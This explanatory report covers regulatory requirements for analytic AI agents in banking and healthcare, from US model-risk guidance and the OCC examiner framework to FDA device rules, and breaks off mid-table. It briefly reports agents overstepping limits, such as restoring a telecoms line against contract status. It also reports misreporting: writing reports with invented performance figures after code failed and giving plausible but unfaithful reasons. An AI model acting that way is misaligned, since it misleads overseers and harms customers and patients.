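# Fairness, explainability, reproducibility and auditability requirements for AI agents in healthcare and finance

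## What is an analytic agent, and why is more asked of it in healthcare and finance?

An analytic agent is a computer system that analyses data with little step-by-step human direction. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, plans the work and carries it out using tools such as databases and code. A person types a question in ordinary language, and the agent finds the data, writes and runs the code, fits a statistical model if the question needs one, and returns a number, a list or a report.

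When a bank, insurer or hospital uses an analytic agent, its output can affect who gets credit, what insurance costs or which patients a nurse contacts. Regulators and researchers ask that such agents be fair, explainable, reproducible and auditable. Large banks already use many kinds of agents. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that 20,000 employees of the US bank BNY are building agents on an in-house platform, and that agents at the Singaporean bank DBS draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 staff.

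### How an agent carries out an analysis

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that OpenAI's staff use to answer questions about company data. The agent makes a plan and uses column names, past queries and internal documents to look for the right tables among some 70,000 datasets. It writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, runs it and inspects the result. A result with zero rows suggests a faulty filter or a faulty join between two tables, so the agent looks for the cause, revises the query and tries again. Finally, it reports its findings with a summary of its assumptions and a link to the underlying results.

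A run is one complete pass by the agent, from instruction to final output. It produces artefacts, the things other people use, such as a script, a fitted model, a table or a report. It can also leave a trace, which is the time-ordered record of prompts, model outputs, tool calls, data read and results returned.

The loop can stretch over a whole analysis. Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, a survey of 45 such systems, divide the work into six stages:

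- understanding the business question and acquiring data
- exploring and plotting the data
- building features, meaning the variables that a model will use
- choosing and fitting a model
- interpreting the results
- deploying the model and monitoring it

Early errors carry into later steps, and the inspection step mainly catches obvious ones. Xu and colleagues list several that are harder to notice. In a many-to-many join, for instance, a customer with two cards and three payments can appear six times, which inflates the totals, but the query still runs and the number still looks plausible. Other gaps come from the user's question. If a user asks about growth without giving dates and ignores a request to clarify, OpenAI's agent may assume the last seven or 30 days.

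### A bank's agent and a hospital's agent

Suppose a bank expects more defaults and asks its agent to find which credit-card limits to cut. That leaves most of the analytic choices to the agent. It needs a target variable, the outcome its model will predict. Predicting any missed payment fills the list with people who pay late and then catch up, while predicting dollars lost shifts it towards people with large limits, including many who have never missed a payment. Income is blank or years out of date for some customers, and the agent can drop them, fill in the median or treat the blank as a warning sign. It may exclude accounts less than six months old because they have too little history, which also protects them from the cut. It also needs a threshold. It could reasonably cut every account with a predicted default risk above 8%, or the riskiest 5% of accounts, but the two rules can affect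 very different numbers of people.

The bank may receive only the list and may not learn which facts about its customers drove the score. There is a precedent for what those facts might be. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2008), which the US consumer-protection agency brought against the card marketer CompuCredit, alleged that the company cut credit limits using an undisclosed "behavioral" score. The score penalised customers for spending at marriage counsellors, pawnshops, tyre-retreading shops, bars and massage parlours, among others. In some cases, CompuCredit cut the limit below the balance the customer already owed and then charged a fee for exceeding it. People built that score, but an agent with access to card transactions and an instruction to predict losses could produce a similar one without being asked to.

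The hospital's agent lists recently discharged patients for a nurse to follow up. Readmission within 30 days is an easy target to count, but the hospital's records may show only readmissions to that hospital, so a patient who went elsewhere or died at home can look like a success. A missing laboratory value often means that no doctor ordered the test, and an agent that fills in the average assumes the patient's result would have been typical. Excluding patients with no telephone number makes sense if the follow-up is a call, but it removes some of the people with the least support. If the nurses can make 40 calls a day, the cutoff falls after the fortieth name, however ill the next patient is.

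Expert analysts make choices like these too. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, compared agents with expert-written programs for detecting skin cancer in photographs. One expert program dropped every image without a skin-tone label and merged all non-malignant diagnoses into a single class. Another also dropped images of conditions that were not growths. The experts knew they had made these choices. Richter and colleagues describe a "responsibility gap" where an agent makes the choices and its user, perhaps a doctor with no training in programming, cannot see them.

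*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) tested how far such choices can move a result. The researchers ran agents 4,946 times on three datasets, fixing the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate for each dataset. They discarded a third of the runs as invalid. In the rest, agents given the same data and question still reached opposite conclusions, and on a dataset about television news and political views they disagreed even about the direction of the effect. The researchers traced the disagreement to choices such as the number of control variables, the type of regression and the pooling of survey years. They had deliberately increased it by setting the language models to vary their output and urging some agents to find support for the hypothesis, so a bank should probably expect somewhat less. However, the bank's instruction is far vaguer than theirs, which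 could increase disagreement.

### The four properties

Fairness means that, under a stated measure, outcomes or errors do not differ between groups without justification. One such measure is the subgroup gap, the difference in a performance or error measure between the best-served and worst-served groups. If the bank cuts the limits of 2% of reliable payers in one group and 5% in another, the gap is three percentage points.

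Explainability is the ability to give a person the reasons for a result in a form they can use or contest. It depends on faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the result. For example, a letter that gives a high balance as the reason for a customer's score is not faithful if the score actually depended on where the customer shopped.

Reproducibility is the ability to get the same result again from the same data and instructions, within a stated tolerance. Even a small tolerance can be too loose near a decision threshold. In a credit experiment in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026), a routine model update changed one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to move it across the threshold between approval and denial.

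Auditability means that someone who did not take part can use records to check what happened and whether it met the rules. It is hard to decide how much to keep. For example, *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a study in which many human teams analysed the same immigration data, and the factors the organisers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variance in the results.

An agent can meet any one of the four requirements while failing the other three. If the bank's cuts fall evenly across groups, the list is fair on the chosen measure. But the score may still come from a model nobody can explain, and the bank may have since overwritten the customer table and may not have kept the trace. Han makes the same point about lenders generally, that an institution can pass a fairness audit and be unable to show why it acted.

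A simple rule can be easy to explain and still fail the other three requirements. If a bank's agent lowers the credit limit on every account that uses more than 90% of it, the bank can give each customer a true and understandable reason, but the rule may still fall hardest on one group. If the bank kept neither that day's balances nor a record of the run, it cannot rebuild the list of affected accounts or show an examiner how the agent selected this rule over others.

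A fixed script run on fixed data will return the same result every time, whether or not that result is fair or explained. The script alone doesn't make the analysis auditable either, because it records only the version the agent kept. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents with opposing prior beliefs studied questions such as whether coffee affects health. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report. The two groups tended to reach different conclusions, often opposite ones, yet 137 of the 160 reported analyses passed an AI review for serious errors of method, and most of a smaller sample also passed human review. A reader who had only the chosen analysis could rerun it but would learn nothing about the other 99 models.

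An agent can be auditable without being fair, explainable or reproducible. A full trace might let an examiner find that the bank's cuts discriminated, that its letters gave false reasons, and that nobody can repeat the run because the vendor has withdrawn the language model.

### Model, run, artefact and decision

Assurance about the bank's agent could concern any of four things: the underlying language model, which an outside vendor usually built; the run that produced the list on a given day; the artefacts, here the script, the fitted risk score and the list itself; or the decision to cut one customer's limit. Meeting a requirement on one of these does not provide assurance about the others, although people often offer evidence about one as if it did.

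An agent built on a strong language model can still produce an unsound run, because what it does also depends on its prompts, tools, data and permissions. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, therefore tests this whole configuration. Hsu and colleagues likewise tie their assurance to the deployment, because an agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials. They also state that their evidence of reliability does not cover fairness or explainability. Testing each component separately is not enough either, because failures often arise from how the planner, memory, tools and users interact, as Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Component Testing*, a mapping of 262 papers.

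A correct output reveals little about how the agent produced it. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) describes a test in which a telecoms agent read that the contract on a line had ended, restored the line anyway, and was scored as successful. The equivalent at the bank would be an agent that reads a policy against using certain data, uses the data anyway, and returns an accurate list.

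An agent can also produce a presentable report without doing the analysis. Richter and colleagues found that a bug had stopped some runs of AIDE, an agent that builds predictive models, from executing any program successfully. The agent, which was using older OpenAI models such as GPT-4.1, still wrote final reports with invented performance figures, so someone who checked only the reports might not have noticed the failure.

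Even a sound script can leave questions open about a decision that affects a person. For example, a score can be accurate across 100,000 accounts but wrong about a customer whose salary goes to another bank. Han distinguishes agents that assist, recommend, act with approval and act alone, and argues that the need for evidence grows at each step. An agent that only summarises a file leaves the lending decision to a person, but if the same agent can refuse a loan, its work must support whatever explanation the lender later gives. Adding a human approver does not fix a bad run, because someone looking at a list of names cannot see that a faulty join doubled the balances used to produce it.

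### Why these sectors ask more

Rahman and colleagues write that agents in healthcare and finance must meet stricter requirements on all four properties, and that these properties matter far less in general-purpose agents (those sold for any task, without controls designed for a regulated sector). They attribute this to high stakes. That is right but rather imprecise, since plenty of business analysis also puts large sums of money at risk. Four features of these sectors explain the difference better.

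The harm is hard to undo. In a hospital, correcting a list cannot help a patient who has already died. In finance, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) studied cuts to credit card limits in *New report explores the impact of credit card line decreases on consumers*. About 67% of the people affected had no recent card delinquency, and the median cut removed about three-quarters of the credit on the card. Typical borrowers outside the top credit tier were then using 94% of their remaining limit. Credit scores fell at around the same time, by a median of 1 to 12 points for people with no recent delinquency. The timing does not prove that the cuts caused the fall, but using more of a card's limit tends to lower a score. Three quarters later, the balances of subprime borrowers, those with low credit scores, were still depressed. An agent that ran again in the meantime would find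 fuller cards and lower scores among the people whose limits it had already cut, and could easily treat both as new signs of risk.

The people affected cannot opt out. A discharged patient may never learn that a list existed. A cardholder whose limit is cut did not apply for anything, and the CFPB's *Credit Card Line Decreases* notes that cardholders sometimes lose credit without warning or a later explanation. They can look for another lender, but with a lower credit score.

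The law often requires reasons for a decision. A US lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms must send an adverse action notice stating its specific reasons. An agent's hidden choices can affect whether that duty arises. An unfavourable change to selected accounts counts as adverse action under eCFR's *§ 202.2 Definitions*, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) excludes action over inactivity, default or delinquency on the account.

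Finally, a decision may be questioned long after it was made. In Han's example, a federal examiner asks six months after a refusal exactly what caused it. Court cases can come much later. CompuCredit had marketed its cards since at least 2001, and the FTC sued in June 2008. The settlement announced that December, which covered other charges besides the hidden score, brought consumers at least $114 million in redress (FTC, 2008). Over seven years, a bank can expect its vendor to change or retire the language model many times, and Han observes that this can leave the bank unable to reproduce an old decision even if it has changed none of its own settings.

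## What do financial supervisors require of an agent?

US bank supervisors have written no binding rules specifically for AI agents. Since 2011 they have expected banks to test, document and monitor the quantitative models they use, a practice called model risk management. In April 2026 they revised their guidance on this practice and left agents out. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for reviewing agents but said the framework creates no new expectations for banks. A bank whose agent cuts credit limits must still obey lending law and operate safely, and an examiner can still ask how the bank knows the agent works.

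### Model risk management from 2011

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) shaped how banks managed model risk for 15 years. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. It defined a model as a method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Credit scoring and loan-loss forecasting both counted. The inputs could rest partly on expert judgement as long as the output was a number.

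The regulators were concerned about both faulty models and sound models that are misapplied. For instance, a default score built on mortgage borrowers might rank them accurately but mislead a bank that applies it to credit-card customers.

Financial supervisors wanted developers to state a model's purpose, document its theory and data, compare it with alternatives and test it on extreme inputs. Developers also had to justify any proxy, meaning data that stands in for something the bank cannot observe. For the credit-limit agent, developers would have to explain why it predicts missed payments instead of dollars lost, and tell users that it had filled blank incomes with the median.

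The bank then had to validate the model. The OCC (2011) named three parts of validation: evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. Reviewers evaluate conceptual soundness by asking whether the design, including its assumptions and choice of data, makes sense. In ongoing monitoring, they check whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change. Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened.

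Outcomes analysis would be difficult for the credit-limit agent. Suppose its score gives a group of accounts an 8% risk of default, the bank cuts their limits, and 12% default. The score may have underestimated the risk, or the cuts may have pushed some customers into default by leaving them short of credit. To distinguish these explanations, the bank could leave limits unchanged for a random sample of the listed accounts and compare default rates. The results might take a year, and the bank's vendor could replace the underlying language model in the meantime.

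The guiding principle was "effective challenge", which the regulators defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. They thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer has poor incentives if their bonus depends on launching the model, and no influence if management can ignore their objections. The regulators also doubted that a model's users would challenge it reliably, because people are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, a card manager with a target for reducing losses may not closely check a list that appears to meet that target.

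### The revision of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve issued the new version as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). With the bulletin, the OCC also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering, and its examiners' handbook on model risk. The OCC (2026) linked the change to a wider effort to "reduce unnecessary burden" on banks.

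The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* retains conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis, monitoring and effective challenge. It narrows the definition of a model to a "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. This excludes simple arithmetic, as well as rule-based software that uses no such theory.

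The agencies also relaxed their expectations for validation. Reviewers still need enough independence to be objective, but the quality of their work now depends on its rigour rather than their position in the organisation. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use a model sooner if it tells users about the limitations and adds controls, such as a cap on use. If reviewers cannot practically assess the theory behind a model, they can compare it with other models or use interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input affects the output.

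The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. Smaller banks generally fall outside it unless they have significant exposure to model risk, for example because they use many complex models. A lender with $5 billion in assets that runs its whole card business on automated scores might still need to consider the guidance.

Banks do not have to follow it, and the agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". However, the agencies reserve the right to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that arise from poor management of model risk.

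Agents appear only in a footnote to the guidance and in the OCC's covering bulletin. The agencies call generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude both from the guidance. Generative AI produces text, code or images, and agentic AI takes actions through tools, so an analytic agent built on a language model is both. The guidance still covers other AI, such as a conventional machine-learning model that predicts default.

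### What still applies to an excluded agent

The same footnote contains the only direct instruction about excluded systems, which is that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide which controls it applies to them. An agent is therefore not exempt from controls, although the bank decides which ones to apply.

The exclusion also may not extend to everything an agent makes. The guidance does not address models that an agent builds, but it covers "traditional statistical and quantitative models". If the credit-limit agent fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate the probability of default, that regression seems to be a traditional model regardless of who or what wrote the code. If the agent instead lists every account that uses more than 90% of its limit, it has applied a simple rule, which the guidance does not cover. If the language model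 itself reads each customer's file and assigns a risk grade, there is no separate statistical model to validate, and the exclusion for generative AI applies.

So whether the guidance applies to the agent's work could depend on which method the agent chooses in a given run. A bank can avoid this uncertainty by specifying the method in its instructions. Otherwise it has to inspect each run to find out which method the agent used.

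When a regression does fall under the guidance, reviewers assess its conceptual soundness by looking at the main modelling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgements and selection of data. A reviewer can ask an employee why they excluded new accounts, but if an agent built the model, the reviewer depends on the trace, which may record what the agent did without giving a reliable reason. An agent that refits the model every month also creates twelve models a year. The bank could validate each one, or validate the procedure and restrict how far the agent may depart from it. The guidance was not written with this choice in mind, but its emphasis on matching effort to risk would probably allow either.

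The agencies recognise that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology behind a product it buys from a vendor, but they still consider it sound practice to understand the product's design and development data and to monitor its performance. A bank that buys access to a language model can measure how the agent performs on its own tasks, but it usually can't examine the model's training data.

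Other laws apply whatever technology the bank uses. Discrimination in lending remains illegal, and the bank may owe an adverse action notice to a customer whose credit terms worsen. The April guidance does not address differences in treatment between groups of customers or set a period for keeping records.

Despite the phrase "no supervisory criticism", examiners can still criticise specific practices that could threaten a bank's soundness, harm consumers or break the law. The OCC's rule on the use of guidance, which CustomsMobile reproduces, allows this and lets examiners cite guidance as an example of sound conduct, though they may not criticise a bank simply for departing from it. If the credit-limit agent doubled some customers' balances through a faulty join and nobody noticed for three months, an examiner could object to the missing checks without citing SR 26-2.

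### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54, introduced the examiner framework on 4 November 2026. The OCC began to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, after an executive order that autumn. The term covers the technologies the OCC had previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and does not refer to machines that surpass people.

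The OCC wrote the framework mainly for systems that the April guidance left out. It applies to ordinary business activities, including credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework is not enforceable and that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess their own systems. Examiners can also use it at community banks, but should adjust their work to the bank's size and risks. The OCC plans to update the document regularly. It says it prepared the text with the help of SI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

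The framework has 16 components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Applied to the credit-limit agent, they lead to questions such as these:

- Purpose: may the agent change a limit, or only propose a change?
- Risk: what happens to customers and to the bank if the list is wrong?
- Control: what stops the agent from using data or taking actions outside its task?
- Oversight: who monitors it, and which executive answers for it?
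- Resilience: can the bank stop the agent, restore wrongly cut limits and carry on without it?
- Assurance: what evidence shows that these controls still work?

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives more detail on the components. Under purpose, a bank may document what the agent is and is not designed to do, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. For the credit-limit agent, this document could forbid the use of data on where customers shop, which would rule out a score like CompuCredit's.

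#### Risk tiers and the credit-limit agent

The OCC offers an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse grow. The method gives more weight to those consequences, the authority the bank has given the AI and the degree of human oversight than to technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

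Morrison Foerster lists factors a bank may consider, including a decision's consequences and reversibility, its effect on customers and finances, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, provenance, permissions and connections to other systems. The credit-limit agent does badly on most of them. Its output reduces people's access to credit, and it reads sensitive financial records. An outside company probably built its language model. The bank can restore a limit quickly, but the harm to the customer is harder to reverse.

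The bank can lower the risk considerably by limiting what the agent may do. If the agent has read-only access and sends a list to a credit officer, the officer may catch the errors from a bad run. If it can write new limits directly into the card system, the same run could affect thousands of customers overnight. On the OCC's factors, the version that changes limits itself belongs in or near the highest tier, and the read-only version belongs lower, even if both use the same code and language model. The read-only version is still not a low-risk use, because its list affects customers' credit.

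How much lower depends on whether the officer can really review the list. The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an output before the bank uses it, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The volume of work can help determine how much human involvement is appropriate. Checking 20,000 accounts at 30 seconds each would take one person about four working weeks. An officer who approves such a list in an afternoon has not reviewed it, so the bank should not count that approval as much of a safeguard. Examining the agent's code and a random sample of accounts would probably catch more errors.

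#### Validation, testing and records

The OCC considers some principles of model risk management useful for agents but lets banks adapt them. A bank may change the scope, frequency and independence of its checks according to the potential consequences, how fast the system changes, how much it relies on outside models and its non-determinism (how much its results vary for the same input). This flexibility is sensible because agents can reach opposite conclusions from one dataset, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu found, but it also leaves banks a great deal of discretion. One bank might repeat each analysis ten times and measure how much the results change, while another might decide that annual checks are enough because the agent changes too quickly for a full validation.

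The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing also depend on how much the use matters. Monitoring may cover average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Rare events are especially important for an agent that writes new code on each run. If 11 monthly runs are accurate and the twelfth uses a faulty join, the yearly average may look acceptable while thousands of customers wrongly lose credit.

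The OCC groups documentation and auditability with testing, vendor risk and internal audit, as evidence that the controls work. Several other components also affect what a bank might record. The bank's inventory of AI systems may link each agent's permitted uses to its owner, provenance and monitoring. Data governance may cover the prompts, outputs and logs the system creates as well as the data the bank supplies, so an examiner could reasonably ask who has access to a run's trace and how long the bank keeps it.

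The framework's wording is permissive throughout. A bank "may" keep an inventory and "may" document an agent's purpose. If it does neither, an examiner cannot cite the framework as a standard the bank has failed to meet. Many banks will probably prepare answers anyway, because the OCC has published the considerations its examiners may use.

### State examiners and the promised federal consultation

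The OCC's framework does not cover every US bank. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, and most of those have well under $30 billion in assets. In September 2026 the agencies' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a playbook for inspecting AI. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), it contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners can choose to use. A small state bank that the April guidance largely excluded may now face detailed questions about its AI.

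Federal supervisors have also been questioning banks outside any published framework. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported that the Federal Reserve and two other leading US regulators were asking banks about their use of advanced AI, including Chinese-developed technology, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The report, which relies on unnamed sources, suggests that supervisors are more immediately worried about cyberattacks and financial stability than about errors affecting individual customers, such as a wrongly reduced card limit.

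In April, the three federal agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request invites comments and can lead to new guidance or rules, but creates no duties itself. The agencies had not yet issued it in mid-May, when the law firm Orrick (2026) noted that the responses might inform future supervisory expectations.

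### Canada, the United Kingdom and Singapore

Other countries have not copied the US exclusion. The consultancy Charles River Associates (2026) says international approaches to model and AI risk are diverging. They differ first in how they define a model.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model includes AI methods and does not require the output to be a number. An agent that reads a file and writes a recommendation therefore seems to qualify as a model, although it would have fallen outside SR 11-7.

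The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, published supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its definition of a model also includes those with qualitative outputs. It calls for documentation detailed enough for an independent expert to understand a model and replicate its results. This is much closer to a reproducibility requirement than the April US guidance, which says only that adequate documentation supports good risk management.

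The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions, and they explicitly include generative AI and AI agents. They cover fairness, explainability, human oversight and testing. Institutions would have 12 months to adapt once the guidelines are final.

Unlike the EU's AI Act, these documents are not legislation, but the Canadian and British supervisors expect firms to follow theirs. Neither has ruled out criticising firms that don't.

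| Instrument | Date | Binding? | Covers agents? | Which of the four properties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (US) | April 2011, replaced April 2026 | No, but supervisors expected banks to follow it | Not by name; numerical outputs only | Explainability to reviewers; auditability |
| SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 (US) | 17 April 2026 | No | No | Explainability and auditability, for other models |
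| OCC examiner framework (US) | 4 November 2026 | No | Yes | Auditability directly; explainability as a risk factor; fairness through data and compliance |
| State examiners' playbook (US) | September 2026 | No; examiners may use it | Covers AI generally | Auditability, through questions and documents |
| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | September 2025, effective May 2027 | Not legislation, but the supervisor expects compliance | Yes, through a broad definition | Explainability; fairness through attention to bias; auditability |
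| SS1/23 (UK) | May 2023, effective May 2024 | Not legislation, but the supervisor expects compliance | Not by name; definition includes qualitative outputs | Explainability; reproducibility; auditability |
| AI risk guidelines (Singapore) | Proposed November 2025 | Guidelines, not legislation | Yes, by name | Fairness and explainability |

### Flexibility or binding rules

Supporters of the US approach argue that guidance written for statistical models does not suit agents and would slow their adoption. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May 2026 that she expected other risk-management and governance practices to support banks' use of generative and agentic AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The OCC wrote in a report quoted in the same article that it wanted these opportunities to be open to all the banks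 it supervises "rather than only a few". Detailed requirements tend to favour large banks, which already employ teams of validators.

Another argument for flexibility is that examiners already have enough power. Patrick Harker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, takes this view in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) and points to tools that examiners can use to make sure AI systems operate safely. The power to act against unsafe practices supports the argument because it doesn't depend on the technology.

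Critics respond that banks still need to know what examiners will accept. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, agrees that SR 11-7 did not fit language models but objects to removing it without a replacement. It predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests its agents and who challenges the results. The article also cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, that SR 11-7 counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. This finding supports the complaint that guidance can have much of the practical effect of a rule without going through the same process. It does not show that SR 11-7 was legally enforceable against banks, because the act requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress and does not determine whether those rules bind banks.

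The OCC's November framework partly addresses this criticism, because banks can now see what OCC examiners may look for. It does not specify how much testing or documentation is enough, and Federal Reserve and FDIC examiners do not have to use it.

In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general urged Congress not to block state legislation on AI. Their letter concerned AI in general, and state law can reach only some of what a national bank does, but their push for enforceable law reflects a weakness in voluntary guidance. Under the US guidance, it is not in itself a violation for a bank to keep no trace of the runs that produced its list of credit-limit cuts. To object, an examiner has to connect the missing trace to an unsafe practice, a risk to consumers or a breach of some other law, and the trace may be the evidence needed to do so.

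A binding rule could require banks to keep the trace, the data and the version of the language model for any run that affects a customer's credit, so that examiners have records to check. It could let banks choose how to build and validate their agents, since rules about methods could quickly become outdated. Banks would have to store the records and protect a larger collection of sensitive data. That is a reasonable objection for low-risk uses but a weak one when an agent can reduce thousands of people's credit.

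## What do health regulators require of an agent?

Unlike bank supervisors, who examine a whole institution whatever software it runs, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products. Its main power over a hospital's agent therefore depends on whether that agent counts as a medical device. Many analytic agents probably do not, but those that do must meet the ordinary rules for devices, because the FDA has written none specifically for generative AI or agents. In August 2026 it published a non-binding discussion paper on how it might test such products.

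### When software is a medical device

US law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and software can qualify. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software, including programs for hospital administration and some programs that advise clinicians. Advisory software, known as clinical decision support, escapes device law only if it meets four criteria, which the law firm Cooley recaps in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026):

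- It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns from recording equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a published guideline.
- It supports or advises a health professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

Under the fourth criterion, software must be explainable to stay unregulated. The criterion depends on the developer's intention. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the software must be intended to enable the review, so that clinicians do not rely primarily on it when they diagnose or treat a particular patient. A developer may therefore be able to meet the criterion even if a nurse never opens the explanation.

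*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the FDA currently interprets the four criteria. This final guidance replaced a 2022 version on 6 January. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that such guidance creates no legally enforceable duties. The new version is more lenient. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the FDA will ease enforcement for certain software that gives a clinician a single diagnosis or treatment. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* adds that the agency will use enforcement discretion for certain prediction software. Under enforcement discretion, a product is still legally a device, but the FDA chooses not to apply the requirements and can later change its mind.

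The FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment. Its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, presented it as a way to promote AI, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the text never specifically mentions AI.

### Which side the follow-up agent falls on

Suppose the hospital's follow-up agent ranks discharged patients by earlier admissions, number of medicines and whether they live alone, and shows these facts beside each name. A nurse can check the facts against the record and reorder the list. This version probably qualifies for the decision-support exemption. If its only purpose is to schedule calls, it might count as administrative software.

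Small changes could make the agent a device. If it fits a model with 300 variables and shows only a score, the nurse cannot review the basis for the ranking. If it reads heart-monitor traces, it fails the first criterion. If it texts patients to tell them whether to come back, its user is no longer a professional. The training company CITI Program describes tools for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory".

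An agent could make some of these changes itself. If told to improve its predictions, it might add the monitor data or replace a short formula with a complex model. It might also list a plausible reason beside each name, even though that reason played no part in the ranking. These reasons would appear to provide a basis for reviewing the ranking but would not. A hospital that wants to stay within the exemption should fix the method and the permitted data in advance, and check that the displayed reasons come from the calculation.

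### The discussion paper's two axes of risk

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency asked 26 questions and took comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA states that the paper does not propose a policy change or specify what evidence manufacturers must supply, and that it leaves open whether current law would permit the approaches it describes.

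Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, describes the proposals in detail. The FDA would place each function of a device on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, in four steps:

- It gives information that directs no action, such as a cardiovascular risk score.
- It gives information that directs action, such as urging someone to seek emergency care.
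- It acts under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts with full autonomy.

The second axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it, from limited to severe. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising a person with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, even though the advice is only information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

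The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating. Functions for patients may rank higher because patients cannot easily check the output. The agency would also look at how a long conversation develops, since a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions. Excessive caution also counts as an error, because a device that sends everyone to the emergency department does harm.

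The follow-up agent's list is an instruction to call these 40 people today, so it directs action rather than just providing information. The agent's worst error is to leave out a patient who needs a call, and nobody reading the 40 names would notice the omission.

In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Covington's lawyers identify several gaps in the FDA's paper. The FDA does not explain which generative functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. A hospital that is unsure whether it needs clearance for its agent could not find out from the paper.

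### Ten elements of benchmarking

A generative device can receive far more kinds of input than anyone could test. The FDA compares this to medical training, where examiners do not test doctors on every case they might meet. It suggests running large numbers of standard tests away from patients, known as benchmarking, and then confirming the results clinically. According to Covington, the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device rather than the foundation model, the general-purpose model underneath it. The tests would draw on ten elements, chosen to suit the device's use and risk.

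| Area | Element | What testers would examine |
|---|---|---|
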